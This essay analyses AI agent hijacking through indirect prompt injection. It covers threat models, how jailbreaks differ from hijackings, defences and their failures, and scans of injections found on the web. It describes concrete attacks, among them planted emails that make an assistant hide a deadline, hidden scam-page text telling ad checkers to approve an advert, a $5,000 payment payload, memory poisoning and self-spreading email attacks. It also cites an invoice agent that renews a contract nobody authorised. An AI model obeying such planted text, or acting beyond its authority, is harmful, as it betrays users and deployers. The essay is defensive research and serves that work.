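# Hijacked AI agents: who attacks, who is harmed, and what the user knows

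## Agents, hijacking and threat models

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, reading the results and deciding on the next step. A language model by itself only produces text, adding a likely continuation to what it is given, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An agent adds tools, such as a mailbox, a web browser or a command line, and a program that operates them at the model's request. People use agents to sort email, book travel, fix software and search the web.

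Agent hijacking occurs when an outsider gets an agent to do what the outsider wants, using access that somebody else gave it. The outsider usually puts instructions in something the agent will read while working, such as an email or a web page. The person who set the task may have done nothing unusual and may notice nothing afterwards. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post by staff of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes hijacking as the latest form of an old computer security weakness, which arises when a system fails to keep trusted instructions separate from outside data.

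### The agent loop

Suppose an organisation sets up an assistant with access to a mailbox. This organisation, the deployer, writes the assistant's standing instructions and gives it separate tools to list messages, open them and mark them as read. The developer, the company that trained the underlying model, is often a different firm. When the user asks which messages need an answer today, the program around the model combines the deployer's instructions, a description of the tools and the user's request into one text and passes it to the model.

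Most agents then follow much the same steps, which OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes for the company's own coding agent. The model either replies to the user or requests a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the surrounding program carries out the call, appends the output to the text it has already sent, and sends the longer text to the model. This repeats until the model replies to the user, normally with an answer but sometimes with a question.

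The mail assistant's model might output a request to list the unread messages on its first pass, a request to open three of them on its second, and a summary on its third. By the third pass, the model's input contains the deployer's instructions, the user's question and the full text of three emails, each written by its sender.

The user sees little of this beyond a single reply at the end, in which the model gives its own account of what it found and did. Most agents keep a history of their tool calls that a user could open. But according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a public competition in attacking agents, these histories are too long and complicated for people to check effectively.

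An agent's autonomy determines how much it does between the user's request and its reply. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for finding security flaws in agents, puts chatbots that act only when prompted at the lowest level of autonomy, and systems that operate as trusted parties with little human supervision at the highest. It places most existing agents between these levels, because they plan and make their own decisions to meet a goal such as scheduling a meeting. The user of a typical agent has therefore already handed over the choice of steps, including what to read.

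### One stream of text

Engineers faced the underlying problem long before language models. Older telephone switches took their commands over the same line that carried callers' voices, so a caller who whistled the right tones could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that a new standard in the 1980s sent commands and voices over different channels, which stopped callers from controlling the switch by whistling.

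Databases have a similar history. A careless website pastes whatever a visitor types into a command in SQL, the language programs use to query databases, and a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can get the database to execute it. This attack, SQL injection, also has a complete remedy, the parameterised query, in which the programmer fixes the command beforehand and the database never interprets the visitor's text as part of it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models allow no such remedy. A database engine handles commands and stored data differently, so there is a separation to enforce, but a model uses all of its input in the same way, to predict the next token. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can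 be.

Developers have tried to supply the missing separation with special markers in the text that show where the deployer's instructions begin and end, where the user is speaking, and which part is tool output. They then train the model to rank the deployer's instructions above the user's and to treat tool output as information rather than instructions. However, the markers are in the same stream of text as everything else, and nothing forces the model to respect them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such markers as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

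*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), an early attempt to measure how well models make this distinction, tested nine models, none of which had a dedicated mechanism for it. Putting the instructions in the deployer's system prompt and the data in the user's message did not solve the problem. Neither rewording the prompts nor further training solved it without making the models less useful.

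In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activations which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then relabelled genuine user messages from 200 conversations as tool output and ran the probe on them. Across four models, the probe still gave a probability of 76 to 88 per cent that the text came from a user, and at most 20 per cent that it came from a tool. These models therefore represent text that sounds like a user's as coming from a user, even when it is labelled as tool output.

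This affects what agents do. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to get an agent to send away a private file while it was summarising a web page. They planted the same command each time and varied only the framing around it. The agent complied 2 per cent of the time when the command was least like user text, as measured by the probe, and 70 per cent of the time when it was most like user text.

The probes covered only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether larger models behave the same way. In one of the four models, the relabelling lowered the user reading from 99.7 to 87.6 per cent. David C's claim that a model draws no distinction at all is therefore right about the architecture but slightly too strong about trained models, which do pick up some sensitivity to labels, though too little to build security on.

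Models nevertheless refuse many planted instructions. In a separate agent test by Ye and colleagues, all models but one obeyed a plainly worded command in at most 2 per cent of attempts. They attribute this to the models having learned to recognise familiar attacks, rather than to recognise that web pages have no authority to instruct them, so the defence fails once an attacker finds an unfamiliar approach. An experiment by CAISI on an older model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is consistent with this explanation. The strongest existing attack got the agent to carry out the adversary's task in 11 per cent of attempts, while attacks that the testers developed specifically for that model succeeded in 81 per cent.

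### Indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system himself. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in untrusted content so that a model reading it follows them. Untrusted content is any text, image or data that the agent reads and that someone other than the user or deployer could have written, so even a harmless newsletter counts.

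David C gives a simple case. A recruiter's system asks a model to score each CV against the requirements of a job, and one candidate, who has no access to the system, hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it. The candidate gains only a favourable score, because the system produces nothing else. If the model can also send email or run programs, the same trick lets an outsider use those tools, and the agent has been hijacked. CAISI uses "hijacking" for both the attack and its success, but it helps to keep the two separate, because an agent that receives an injection and ignores it has not been hijacked.

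Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the person prompting the model was also the attacker, and they asked what follows when the attacker is someone else. They built a mock assistant on GPT-4 and an older model, with tools for searching the web, reading and sending email, consulting an address book and storing notes. The tools returned prepared content and had no access to real systems. They also tested a commercial product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page the user had open beside it. They hid their instructions in parts of the page's code that a browser does not display.

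The planted instructions steered both systems. Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed a known jailbreak (an attempt, normally by the user, to get around the developer's rules), but it followed such text when it came from a web page. In most cases the instructions kept working for the rest of the conversation. The attackers also didn't have to specify much. In one test the instructions told the model to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion, but not how. The model began with small talk about the user's plans and work, learned that the user was a journalist, and asked whether they wrote under their own name.

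Greshake and colleagues used such trials and older classifications of computer attacks to draw up a taxonomy of what an injection can achieve: gathering information, fraud, intrusion into a system, spreading malicious software, manipulating what the user is told, and making a service unusable. They claim to be first, and later work supports them. Dziemian and colleagues credit them, together with a 2022 paper by Perez and Ribeiro, with formalising the distinction between direct and indirect injection. The 2023 experiments are weak evidence of how often attacks succeed, because they are demonstrations with few counts, and the attempts on a code-completion tool were much less effective inside larger programs. They did show that the attack was possible and that its target could be an innocent user.

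### What a threat model contains

An agent's security depends on who is attacking it and what they can do. An assistant might withstand a stranger who can only send it email but fail against someone who controls one of its tools. Security engineers therefore begin with a threat model, which describes the assets they want to protect (money, files, a person's ability to make decisions based on correct information), whom they are protecting, who the adversary is, what the adversary wants, what the adversary can and cannot do, and whom they assume the system may trust.

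Zhang and colleagues describe a threat model with three parties: the attacker, the agent and the user. The attacker cannot access the agent directly but controls something it will fetch, such as a web page, a code repository or a third-party tool. The attacker's goals include changing the agent's behaviour, stealing the user's data and getting the agent to act without authorisation. An attack can harm the agent system as well as the user, for example by tying the system up with slow tasks.

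Three parties are enough for finding flaws in software, but too few for working out who could have prevented an attack, because the defenders control different things. The developer can retrain the model. The deployer can remove a tool or keep certain data out of the agent's reach. The user can usually do none of these, and mainly decides what to ask for. Security writers often use "developer" for both the company that trains the model and the one that builds the agent, which hides this difference. Everyone else whose words might reach the agent is an outsider, and most outsiders mean no harm. The adversary is whoever deliberately tries to make the agent act against the interests of those it serves or affects. In a hijacking, the adversary is typically an outsider, while the user and the deployer are treated as trusted.

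An attacker's capabilities are easy to underestimate, because a person who can only send an email appears to have very little power. David C recommends assuming that an injection could do any damage an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. On this assumption, the possible damage depends far more on which tools the deployer gives the agent than on the sender's own access.

### The email about the contract deadline

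In one scenario from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The messages it retrieves include a genuine one about a contract deadline and another that poses as ordinary marketing. The marketing message contains instructions to mark the deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary. In the successful attack, the assistant does both and gives the user a normal-looking summary of the inbox. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues had already listed hiding emails from a personal assistant as a possible attack.

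The adversary is an outsider who wrote the false marketing message and has no account or password on the system. The adversary attacks through the body of one email, which the model receives as tool output during its normal loop. The person harmed is the user, and the assets at risk are the user's knowledge of the deadline and the money that depends on the contract. Neither the deployer nor the developer wanted this outcome, but the deployer gave the assistant the power to mark messages as read, and the developer's model failed to treat the marketing text as mere data.

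Attackers in this scenario also have a lot of information, since contestants could see the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to bring about. Dziemian and colleagues concede that this is more generous than real conditions, where an attacker would first have to discover details such as the target email's identifier. Someone on the other side of the negotiation might know that the contract exists, but a bulk spammer is unlikely to.

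Nothing the assistant does here looks out of place. Marking email as read is a normal part of sorting it, and a summary has to leave something out. The assistant doesn't delete anything or send anything to a stranger. The user sees a plausible list of urgent messages that omits the most important one. When they open the mailbox later, that message will already be marked as read.

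## How the adversary differs between a chatbot and an agent

Writers on agent security often introduce the subject by contrasting agents with chatbots. In their account, the attacker of a chatbot is its user, who tries to make the model produce something its developer forbids, while the attacker of an agent is an outsider who reaches it through what it reads, and the user is the victim. In *Hacking AI agents*, a lecture for a course at Cornell Tech, Jha considers the objection that people who jailbreak a chatbot are attacking only their own chatbot, so the harm is hard to see. He replies that making protected information easier to obtain is a harm, then turns to a threat he considers more potent. In his example, a user asks an assistant what to do on Roosevelt Island, and the assistant finds a Reddit post on the topic that contains an instruction to language models.

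The contrast fits the typical cases and explains why a defence designed for a chatbot can miss an attack on an agent. It works less well as a definition, because it concerns who wrote the text the model is reading. "Chatbot" and "agent" describe what a system can do, which does not always determine who wrote that text.

### How a jailbreak differs from a hijacking

An attack's source is a better guide than its wording to whether it is a jailbreak or a hijacking. In a jailbreak, the user supplies the hostile text and knows what it is for, whereas in a hijacking, a third party writes it and the user may never read it. The wording is unreliable because an outsider's injection may itself contain a jailbreak, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

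Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, express the difference formally. In slightly simplified notation, an agent *A* chooses its next tool call *T* from the deployer's instructions *S*, the user's request *U*, the history *H* of earlier calls and results, and the outside content *C*:

*T* = *A*(*S*, *U*, *H*, *C*)

In a direct injection, the adversary acts as the user and adds a malicious instruction *d* to the request *U*, so the agent receives *U* + *d*. This attack needs no outside content. In an indirect injection, the honest user's request *U* is unchanged, and the adversary adds *d* to outside content *C*, so the agent receives *C* + *d*. In both cases, the adversary wants a tool call that departs from what the deployer and an honest user intended.

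A jailbreak breaks the developer's or deployer's rules, usually with the user's approval, whereas a hijacking goes against the user's wishes and may break none of the developer's rules. For example, a mail assistant is allowed to forward emails, so forwarding one is an attack only if the user never asked for it. A filter that looks for forbidden subjects, such as weapons or malware, would not flag the request.

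Testers can usually judge a chatbot jailbreak by checking whether the reply contains forbidden material. To judge a hijacking, they have to check what the agent did, since its reply may be ordinary. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed jailbreaking in agents and found that jailbreaks also require checking the agent's actions once a model has tools. In their tests on two small models, a defence could suppress the unsafe final answer while the agent's planning, memory or tool use remained compromised.

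Against jailbreaks, deployers can screen what the user types and what the model replies. Vassilev and colleagues add that deployers can monitor users, check their identities and ban those who appear malicious. In a hijacking, the account belongs to the victim, so a ban would punish the wrong person and leave the attacker free to write another web page. A filter against hijacking has to screen what the tools return before it reaches the model.

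*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) assumes that users have no interest in harming the system, so its filter leaves the user's prompt alone and cleans only what the tools return. The filter deletes any passage addressed to an AI system, without trying to judge whether it is malicious, on the principle that data should not contain commands. One training example is an email that asks its human recipient to post some documents and make a payment, then tells an email assistant to send summaries of bank statements to an outside address. The labels mark only the passage meant for the assistant.

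Das and colleagues tested the filter on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 realistic agent tasks with 629 attack cases. One version reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o from about 35 per cent to 3.5 per cent. With that version, the agent completed 77 per cent of its tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 69 per cent without the filter. A more conventional detector, which stops the agent whenever it suspects an injection, reduced the attack success rate to zero, but the agent completed only 7 per cent of its ordinary tasks. Das and colleagues can delete every instruction only because they have already decided whom to trust. Doing the same to a chatbot user's messages would make no sense, because nearly everything a user types to a model is an instruction to it.

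AgentVisor treats both the user and outside content as possible adversaries, with a separate check for each. A supervising model inspects every tool call the agent proposes, without seeing the raw outside content. It checks whether the deployer's instructions permit the tool, to catch a hostile user, and whether the call's purpose fits the user's request, to catch hostile content. Another check compares details such as an email's recipient with the request. Each check depends on someone being honest. For example, comparing a tool call with the user's request is useful only if that request is genuine.

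Ying and colleagues report that AgentVisor reduced attack success to 0.65 per cent, but they tested only hand-written attacks. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes a study in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections, using methods that adapt to the defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers for the majority of them had reported success rates near zero.

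With no defence in place, Ying and colleagues tested the same seven styles of attack in the user's text and in outside content. In the user's text, every style succeeded in at least 83 per cent of cases. In outside content, six of the seven succeeded in less than 4 per cent. The seventh, which succeeded in 45 per cent, came from AgentDojo and, as Jha's slides show, poses as an important message from the user. The route cannot account for the whole gap, because the two routes were tested on different benchmarks, and the planted attacks had to produce actual tool calls while the typed ones only had to replace one language task with another. But the only style that did well in outside content imitates the user, which fits what Ye and colleagues found about text that sounds like a user's.

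### Competing definitions

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues formally distinguishes direct from indirect attacks. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's primary user and reaches the model by submitting queries. Such an attack is a jailbreak if it aims to get around restrictions on the model's output, and a direct prompt injection if the user's text comes after more trusted instructions, such as those of the application's designer. An indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, who needs "resource control", meaning the ability to alter documents, web pages or other material that the model will take in.

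They are more careful than the common claim about who is harmed. They write that an indirect injection harms the primary user "in many cases", but they do not make this harm part of the definition. They also do not confine the malicious user to chatbots. A user may attack an agent directly to manipulate its tool calls, for example to make the systems behind it execute database commands of the user's choosing. The definitions therefore specify the attacker's position but not the victim, which seems right.

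Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", raised a different objection in his post *Adversarial Machine Learning*. He said an earlier edition of NIST's report wrongly classed jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. The 2025 edition partly fixes this by putting jailbreaks and direct prompt injections under the wider heading of direct prompting attacks, so a jailbreak no longer has to be an injection. But the report's index still labels the whole category "Prompt Injection".

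Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that many people take prompt injection to mean tricking a model into saying something embarrassing. Developers who believe this often ignore the problem, because they think a recipe for napalm would embarrass only the model's vendor. They then build applications that let a stranger steal their users' data.

Willison, however, distinguishes attacks on an application from attacks on a model, not users from outsiders. The blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes his definitions, under which an attack is prompt injection only if it works by joining untrusted user input to a trusted prompt from the application's developer, while jailbreaking is an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into the model. The untrusted party in this wording is the application's own user. If a company offers a translation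 service and a customer types a command that makes it write advertisements instead, the customer has carried out a prompt injection without involving an outsider or subverting a safety filter. The common claim therefore needs a further premise about who the attacker is.

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey covering 128 papers, classify attackers by the access they have at the moment of the attack:

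- An external adversary cannot interact with the agent but can alter something it may retrieve. Kim and colleagues regard this as the most constrained position and also as highly realistic.
- A user-level adversary can put text into the agent's input, either by typing it or by slipping it into input that is otherwise harmless.
- An internal adversary can reach the agent's own components, for example by planting a hidden behaviour in the model or writing false entries into its memory. This is the most dangerous position and the hardest to obtain.

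A simple chatbot has a single path of attack, from the user's input to the model's output. An agent can also be attacked through its tools, its memory and its surroundings, so it faces new adversaries in addition to those a chatbot already has. The common claim is wrong to suggest that one adversary replaces another.

Mia and colleagues separate the route of an attack from its aim. An attacker may insert hostile text through the user's prompt, a retrieved page, the agent's memory or a message from another agent, and may use any of these routes to steal data, redirect the task or get around a safety policy. They count an injection as a jailbreak only if it bypasses an explicit safety policy of the model or the agent. The email that hid the contract deadline would not count, because it only redirected a permitted task. A web page that got an agent to write malware the agent's developer forbids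 would be both a jailbreak and a hijacking. This scheme is the most useful of those described because it allows such a case to belong to both categories.

### Four combinations of user and content

If an attack's route is separate from its aim, then whether the user is honest is also separate from whether the content is clean. This gives four combinations, because the user can be honest or dishonest and the content can be clean or malicious.

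| | Clean content | Hostile content |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest user** | No adversary: a clerk asks an agent to process approved invoices. | Hijacking: a spam email tells a mail agent to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. |
| **Malicious user** | Misuse: a customer talks a shop's service agent into a refund that the shop's rules forbid. | Combined attack: a customer uploads a receipt containing hidden instructions and asks the shop's agent to process it. |

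Agents can fall anywhere in the table, although the common claim is that they belong in the top right and chatbots in the bottom left.

An honest user with clean content has no adversary but may still suffer a loss. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that notices a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to enter a contract. A deployer who thinks only about attackers will not plan for such losses.

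The combined attack gets the least attention, though Mia and colleagues include it in their threat model, where the ordinary adversary controls both the user's input and the content from outside. The customer in the table types a polite request, so a filter on the user's messages wouldn't catch the attack. The hostile text is in a document, as in a hijacking, but the user put it there and the shop loses the money. Anyone who assumed the user was innocent because the text was in a document would blame the wrong person.

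### Exceptions to the common claim

Chatbot users were victims of attacks well before most people had heard of agents. Greshake and colleagues, for example, attacked Bing Chat in 2023. Willison lists other products in which he saw attacks that could extract private data: ChatGPT in April 2023, its plugins in May, Google's Bard in November and the writing service Writer.com in December. The vendors promptly fixed almost all the cases on his list, usually by closing the channel through which the data could leave.

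Willison points out that loading an image is enough to open that channel, because the request may go to the attacker's server and the image's address can carry stolen text. A link that the user clicks also works. These products were still chatbots in the plain sense of the word, and people who used them in 2023 had no reason to think otherwise. One could defend the common claim by calling a system that reads web pages and loads images a kind of agent, which has some merit but departs from that plain sense.

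The claim also fails in the other direction, because users attack agents. Jha mentions two cases, one at an airline and one at a car dealership, in which people prompted a company's agent for their own purposes. He describes such attacks as privilege escalation, in which the user gains access to tools that the deployer never meant to provide, and concedes that the threat model seems somewhat contrived. It is more realistic than he suggests, because any business that lets an agent grant refunds or change bookings gives its customers a reason to attack it, and the business is then the victim.

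Users can also direct an agent to harm third parties. Mia and colleagues describe AgentHarm as a benchmark that measures whether agents will use tools to complete harmful multi-step tasks when the prompt contains a jailbreak. They note that it is restricted to English, relies on tools made for the test, and leaves out attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation. It therefore does not measure how well an agent resists a user who adjusts the request after each refusal. Such misuse shows that an agent's user is not always the victim. When the user is the attacker, a defence that protects the user's intentions also protects the attack.

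One person can be both user and outsider. Mia and colleagues describe MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary queries to plant material in an agent's memory, which the agent retrieves during a later interaction. If several people share the agent, the attacker plants the material as a user but is an outsider by the time the next person asks a question. OpenAI's guide to agent security lists this among the failures to test for and warns that a harmful influence may persist across users and tasks.

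The definitions are hardest to apply when hostile text reaches the agent through an honest user's own input. Some services accept a prompt as part of a web address, so anyone who clicks the link finds text already entered. A user may also copy a passage from a web page, including words in a colour that makes them invisible, and paste it into a request for a summary. In both cases an outsider wrote the hostile words, but the agent receives them as the user's input.

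NIST's definition of a direct attack (Vassilev and colleagues) requires the attacker to be the primary user, but the attacker here is someone else. Their definition of an indirect attack fits better, particularly for pasted text, because it requires a third party who controls a resource. However, they have in mind an attacker who works through the data that a system takes in. Kim and colleagues come closest, because their user-level adversary may insert text into a harmless user's input. But "user-level" describes the adversary's access and could easily mislead a reader about who the adversary is.

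Defences have the same difficulty. Das and colleagues' filter cleans tool output, so it would never examine the pasted passage. AgentVisor compares each tool call with the user's request, but the request now contains the attacker's instruction, so a call that obeys the attacker could pass. In Ying and colleagues' notation, the agent receives *U* + *d* although no adversary is acting as the user, and a system that treats the user's input as the user's wishes cannot detect this.

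### Untrusted content and the power to act

If a chatbot's user can be a victim and an agent's user can be an attacker, perhaps another distinction matters more than the one between chatbots and agents. Willison proposes the "lethal trifecta", under which a system is open to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The trifecta covers only theft, as he acknowledges, and an injection can do plenty of other damage.

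Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three requires supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta's example is the mail agent in the table. The theft fails if the agent reads only messages from trusted senders, has no access to the inbox, or cannot write to strangers without approval.

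Willison welcomed the rule but objected that an agent combining untrustworthy input with the ability to change things can do harm even without sensitive access. Meta's diagram had marked that combination as safe. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, answered that sensitive access was meant to include access to any system that matters for the user's security, so an agent without it could change things only somewhere like an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

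The answer makes the rule consistent but less useful. An agent that can change only what does not matter has no power an attacker would want. The rule then comes close to a ban on giving consequential powers to agents that read untrusted content, and the deployer has to work out which powers are consequential before the rule can help.

This combination is a better guide to danger than the words "chatbot" and "agent", but it does not separate users who are attackers from users who are victims. The customer who talks a service agent into a refund needs the agent's power to act but no untrusted content beyond his own messages. An injection can also harm an honest user through an assistant that can only read and report. If it makes the assistant omit the email about the contract deadline from a summary, the user could lose the contract, though Meta sets aside misinformation in an agent's response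 as a less serious outcome.

The content a system reads determines who can be an adversary, and the system's power to act determines how much that adversary can do without anyone's help. A hijacked chatbot with no tools must get its user to do something harmful, such as reveal a name or trust a false answer, and the user has at least a chance to refuse. A hijacked agent with a payment tool can send money without the user doing anything.

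### The instruction hierarchy

Developers train their models to rank instructions by how much they trust the source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) proposed this ranking, which puts the deployer first, then the user, then whatever a tool returns. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranking source. If the deployer says to discuss only cooking and the user asks for tax advice, the model should decline. If the user asks for a summary of a web page and the page contains an instruction to send an email, the model should write the summary and ignore the instruction.

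The ranking addresses both of the threat models that the common claim assigns to different systems. Putting the deployer above the user guards against a malicious user, and putting the user above the tools guards against a malicious outsider. Das and colleagues report that the method improved the protection of system prompts by 63 per cent. System prompts contain the deployer's instructions, so this figure measures a benefit to the deployer and does not show how well the ranking protects a user whose agent reads a hostile page.

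The hierarchy also ranks text by the position in which it arrives, which may not reflect who wrote it. A command in a pre-filled link receives the user's rank, whoever wrote it. A malicious user keeps the user's full authority if the request doesn't conflict with anything the deployer said, and then only the developer's general safety training might stop it. The ranking doesn't protect users against a dishonest deployer either, since it places the deployer above them. Even an honest user can create a problem by asking an agent to work through a list of jobs in a shared file. The agent can't do the task without taking direction from a source that ranks at the bottom, but doing so lets anyone who can edit the file give it work.

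Hostile content does not have to contain a command that conflicts with the user's. Jha describes an attack on a team of agents in which one agent coordinates the others. The user asks for the contents of a web page. The page returns a false message that access was denied, with apparently helpful suggestions for getting in. The coordinating agent revises its plan, as it should when it meets an obstacle, and tells another agent to download and run a file that turns out to be malicious. Each step looks reasonable on its own. A model trained to ignore every suggestion in a tool's output would resist the attack, but it could not recover from a genuine error.

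A ranking also doesn't help if the model mistakes who is speaking, which the experiments by Ye and colleagues showed can happen. More recent advice relies less on the model's judgement. In its August 2026 guide for companies, OpenAI advises them to assume that context is untrusted and to prevent it from authorising consequential actions by itself. It adds that "Instructions alone are a weak defense." In the guide's main example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a fault, and a file in the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. OpenAI recommends that repository policies block both changes and that the agent be allowed to propose a fix but not to merge it into the finished software.

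These limits operate outside the model, so they apply whether the hostile text came from an outsider, the user, or a link the user clicked. They also apply when there is no hostile text and the agent has made a mistake. But they cannot prevent an agent from misusing a power that its task requires, such as a mail assistant's freedom to leave messages out of a summary.

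## Who hijacks an agent, and what they control

Limits on an agent's tools apply no matter who wrote the hostile text, but a deployer deciding which sources to keep away from the agent also has to know who can write to those sources and why they would attack. Most hijackers are what Kim and colleagues call external adversaries, who have no direct access to the agent. This category includes a prankster with a blog, the supplier of a plug-in and the marketing department of a software company.

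These outsiders differ mainly in what they can write to and what they need to know.

| Adversary | Usual aim | Can write to | Needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of a page, email or review | Money, data, a favourable verdict or a joke | One item the agent may read | Very little for a web page; an address for an email |
| Supplier of a tool or add-on | Payment, or control of the user's machine | The tool's description, documentation, code and output | Which tasks lead agents to such a tool |
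| Business seeking recommendations | Customers | Its own website, and links that open the user's assistant | How the assistant accepts a prompt from a link |
| Another user of a shared agent | Influence over what the agent does for everyone else | Memory or files that the agent keeps for all its users | What the others are likely to ask |
| Outsider who reaches one agent through another | Use of tools that the agent reading the content lacks | Content that one agent reads and reports on | How agents report errors and progress to each other |

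An outsider usually knows less than a tester. Someone who writes a public web page can't see which agent will read it, what the user asked for or which tools the agent has. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov note in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) that attack success rates on the AgentDojo benchmark rose by 10 per cent when the attacker could include details such as the model's name and the user's. CAISI's testers gained far more by developing attacks for one particular model. The results come from different experiments, but they suggest that practising on the model helps an attacker more than knowing such details. An outsider can get that practice by paying for access to the same model.

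### Authors of pages, emails and reviews

*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes twelve cases from live websites and a scam page that the team first reported in December 2025. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained instructions telling any AI system that checks advertisements to approve this one.

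The scammer evidently knew what an advertisement checker does but not which defences it had, so they put 24 separate injections on the same page. Some were in zero-size text or white text on a white background. Others were encoded, written in several languages, or split into fragments that a model would read as one sentence. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack got past a working advertisement checker.

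Among the remaining cases, the website of a spa in Costa Rica contained hidden instructions to write only positive reviews of the spa, and a personal website had instructions for AI systems to rate its owner as an extremely qualified job candidate. Another page had instructions meant to make agents buy a pair of running shoes for $45.

An attacker can hijack an agent through a website that someone else owns. Triedman and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize an internet forum where a stranger has left a malicious post. The forum's operator may be honest, so a list of trusted websites would not protect this user.

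Email lets an attacker reach material that is not public. Google (2025) says that emails, documents and calendar invitations can carry instructions to steal a user's data. The sender of an email needs only an address and a message that gets past the spam filter. Unlike the author of a web page, the sender can also choose the recipient.

Triedman and colleagues describe an experiment by Cohen and others in a simulated company where every email program had a language model attached. The researchers wrote a message that got these models to copy it into further emails, which carried confidential data along a chain of mailboxes. The attack's success depended on the model and on how the system retrieved older messages. The attacker had to write to only one mailbox, because the victims' own assistants sent the message on.

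### Injections on the open web

Researchers don't need permission to search public web pages for injections, so most of the evidence about what outsiders attempt comes from the web. Google published the largest search in April 2026. It used Common Crawl, an archive that stores a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month.

Google's researchers first searched the archive for familiar phrases, such as an instruction to ignore earlier instructions. Most matches were harmless, because security articles and research papers quote the same phrases. The researchers then used the company's Gemini model to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it was out of place on its page, and people checked the results.

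Many of the injections that remained were pranks, such as an invisible instruction to change the assistant's tone. Others were meant to add useful context to AI summaries, promote a business, or keep AI systems away. One page sent AI readers to a second page that never finished loading. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete the files on a user's machine. It judged most of these to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners and saw little use of the advanced methods that researchers had published.

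Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of pages, so the growth could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It calls only theft and destruction "malicious" in its list of findings, so the figure probably excludes businesses promoting themselves. The archive also leaves out most social media and any site that requires a login, and a search for known phrases misses attackers who avoid them.

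In the same week, the security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten pages that the company found by searching live sites for four such phrases. Two of the pages concern payments. One has a hidden comment with a PayPal link and instructions to send $5,000 and confirm the purchase. The other has a donation link in its metadata, the part of a page that describes it to machines.

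Sewani argues that the exact sum, link and steps in the PayPal example show that its author meant it for immediate use. It could also be a joke, since an agent would almost certainly refuse to transfer $5,000. Others among the ten examples tell the model to write a poem about corn or repeat the word "cows", and one is filed under the label "AI funnies". Another page tells the model not to reveal "the flag", the usual term for the prize in a hacking exercise. Sewani reads templates that recur across several sites as a sign of organised tools, but people also copy jokes. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the two reports, notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

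The counts in such reports can't be added together because the same site can appear in more than one. Unit 42 listed the site with the $5,000 request a month before Forcepoint did. In Unit 42's data, the most common aim was to make the model produce irrelevant output (28.6 per cent), followed by destroying data (14.2 per cent) and getting past content moderation (9.5 per cent). These figures are an odd basis for its claim that attackers are "actively" weaponising the technique, although a rare attack can still be serious.

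Above all, a scan cannot show how many agents obeyed. It finds the text on a page but not the agents that later read it, and any resulting deletion or payment happens in a private session. To count successful attacks, researchers would need the agents' tool histories, which deployers hold, or records from victims and payment companies. Neither Google nor Forcepoint reports an agent that carried out such instructions. Sewani's claim that every case ends with a real-world action describes how the attack is supposed to work, not what Forcepoint observed.

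### Suppliers of tools and add-ons

The security company Zscaler gave the malicious pages it had found to its own agents. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) describes two campaigns, and in one of them the adversary poses as a supplier.

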